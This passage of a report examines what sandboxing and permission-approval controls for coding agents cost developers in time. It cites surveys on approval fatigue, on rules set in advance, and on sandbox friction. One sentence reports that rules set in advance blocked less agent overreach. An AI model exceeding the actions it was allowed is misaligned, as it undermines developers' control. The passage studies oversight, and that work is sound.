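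Anthropic also says that business customers who use automated review submit about 25% more pull requests. This is closer to a measure of output, but it applies to automated review, not sandboxing. Developers who chose automated review may already have been using agents more heavily, and a count of pull requests doesn't account for their size or correctness.

### Developers' own time

Researchers have asked developers about their habits and counted their approvals, but none of these studies measured how many hours developers gain or lose when a company adds enforcement.

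In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Isolation seems to make people more willing to delegate, as 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled environment. That could save time but also lead to more approvals that nobody has thought about.

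Letting developers write their own rules may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who could set rules in advance mostly chose "ask", so they still had to make the decisions during the work. Their rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to a model did.

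*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) comes closer to measuring time. It recorded developers working with coding agents and calculated the share of each session they spent on activities such as writing prompts, reading output and watching the agent. But it treated approving an action as a momentary event and counted approvals without timing them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed the same developers about reviewing code and approving actions, which earlier studies had mostly treated separately. The survey covered practices, so it doesn't show how long approvals took either.

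*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) gives some evidence about what makes sandboxes inconvenient. It surveyed 68 users of coding agents, of whom 26 currently used a sandbox and seven had used one before. Of those 33, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set everything up again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. The respondents were recruited mainly through professional and university contacts, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so ordinary developers might struggle more.

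A company could collect better evidence during its own rollout by randomly choosing which teams get the policy first. It could then compare how long similar tasks take with and without the controls, including the time developers spend fixing failed builds and waiting for exceptions to the policy.
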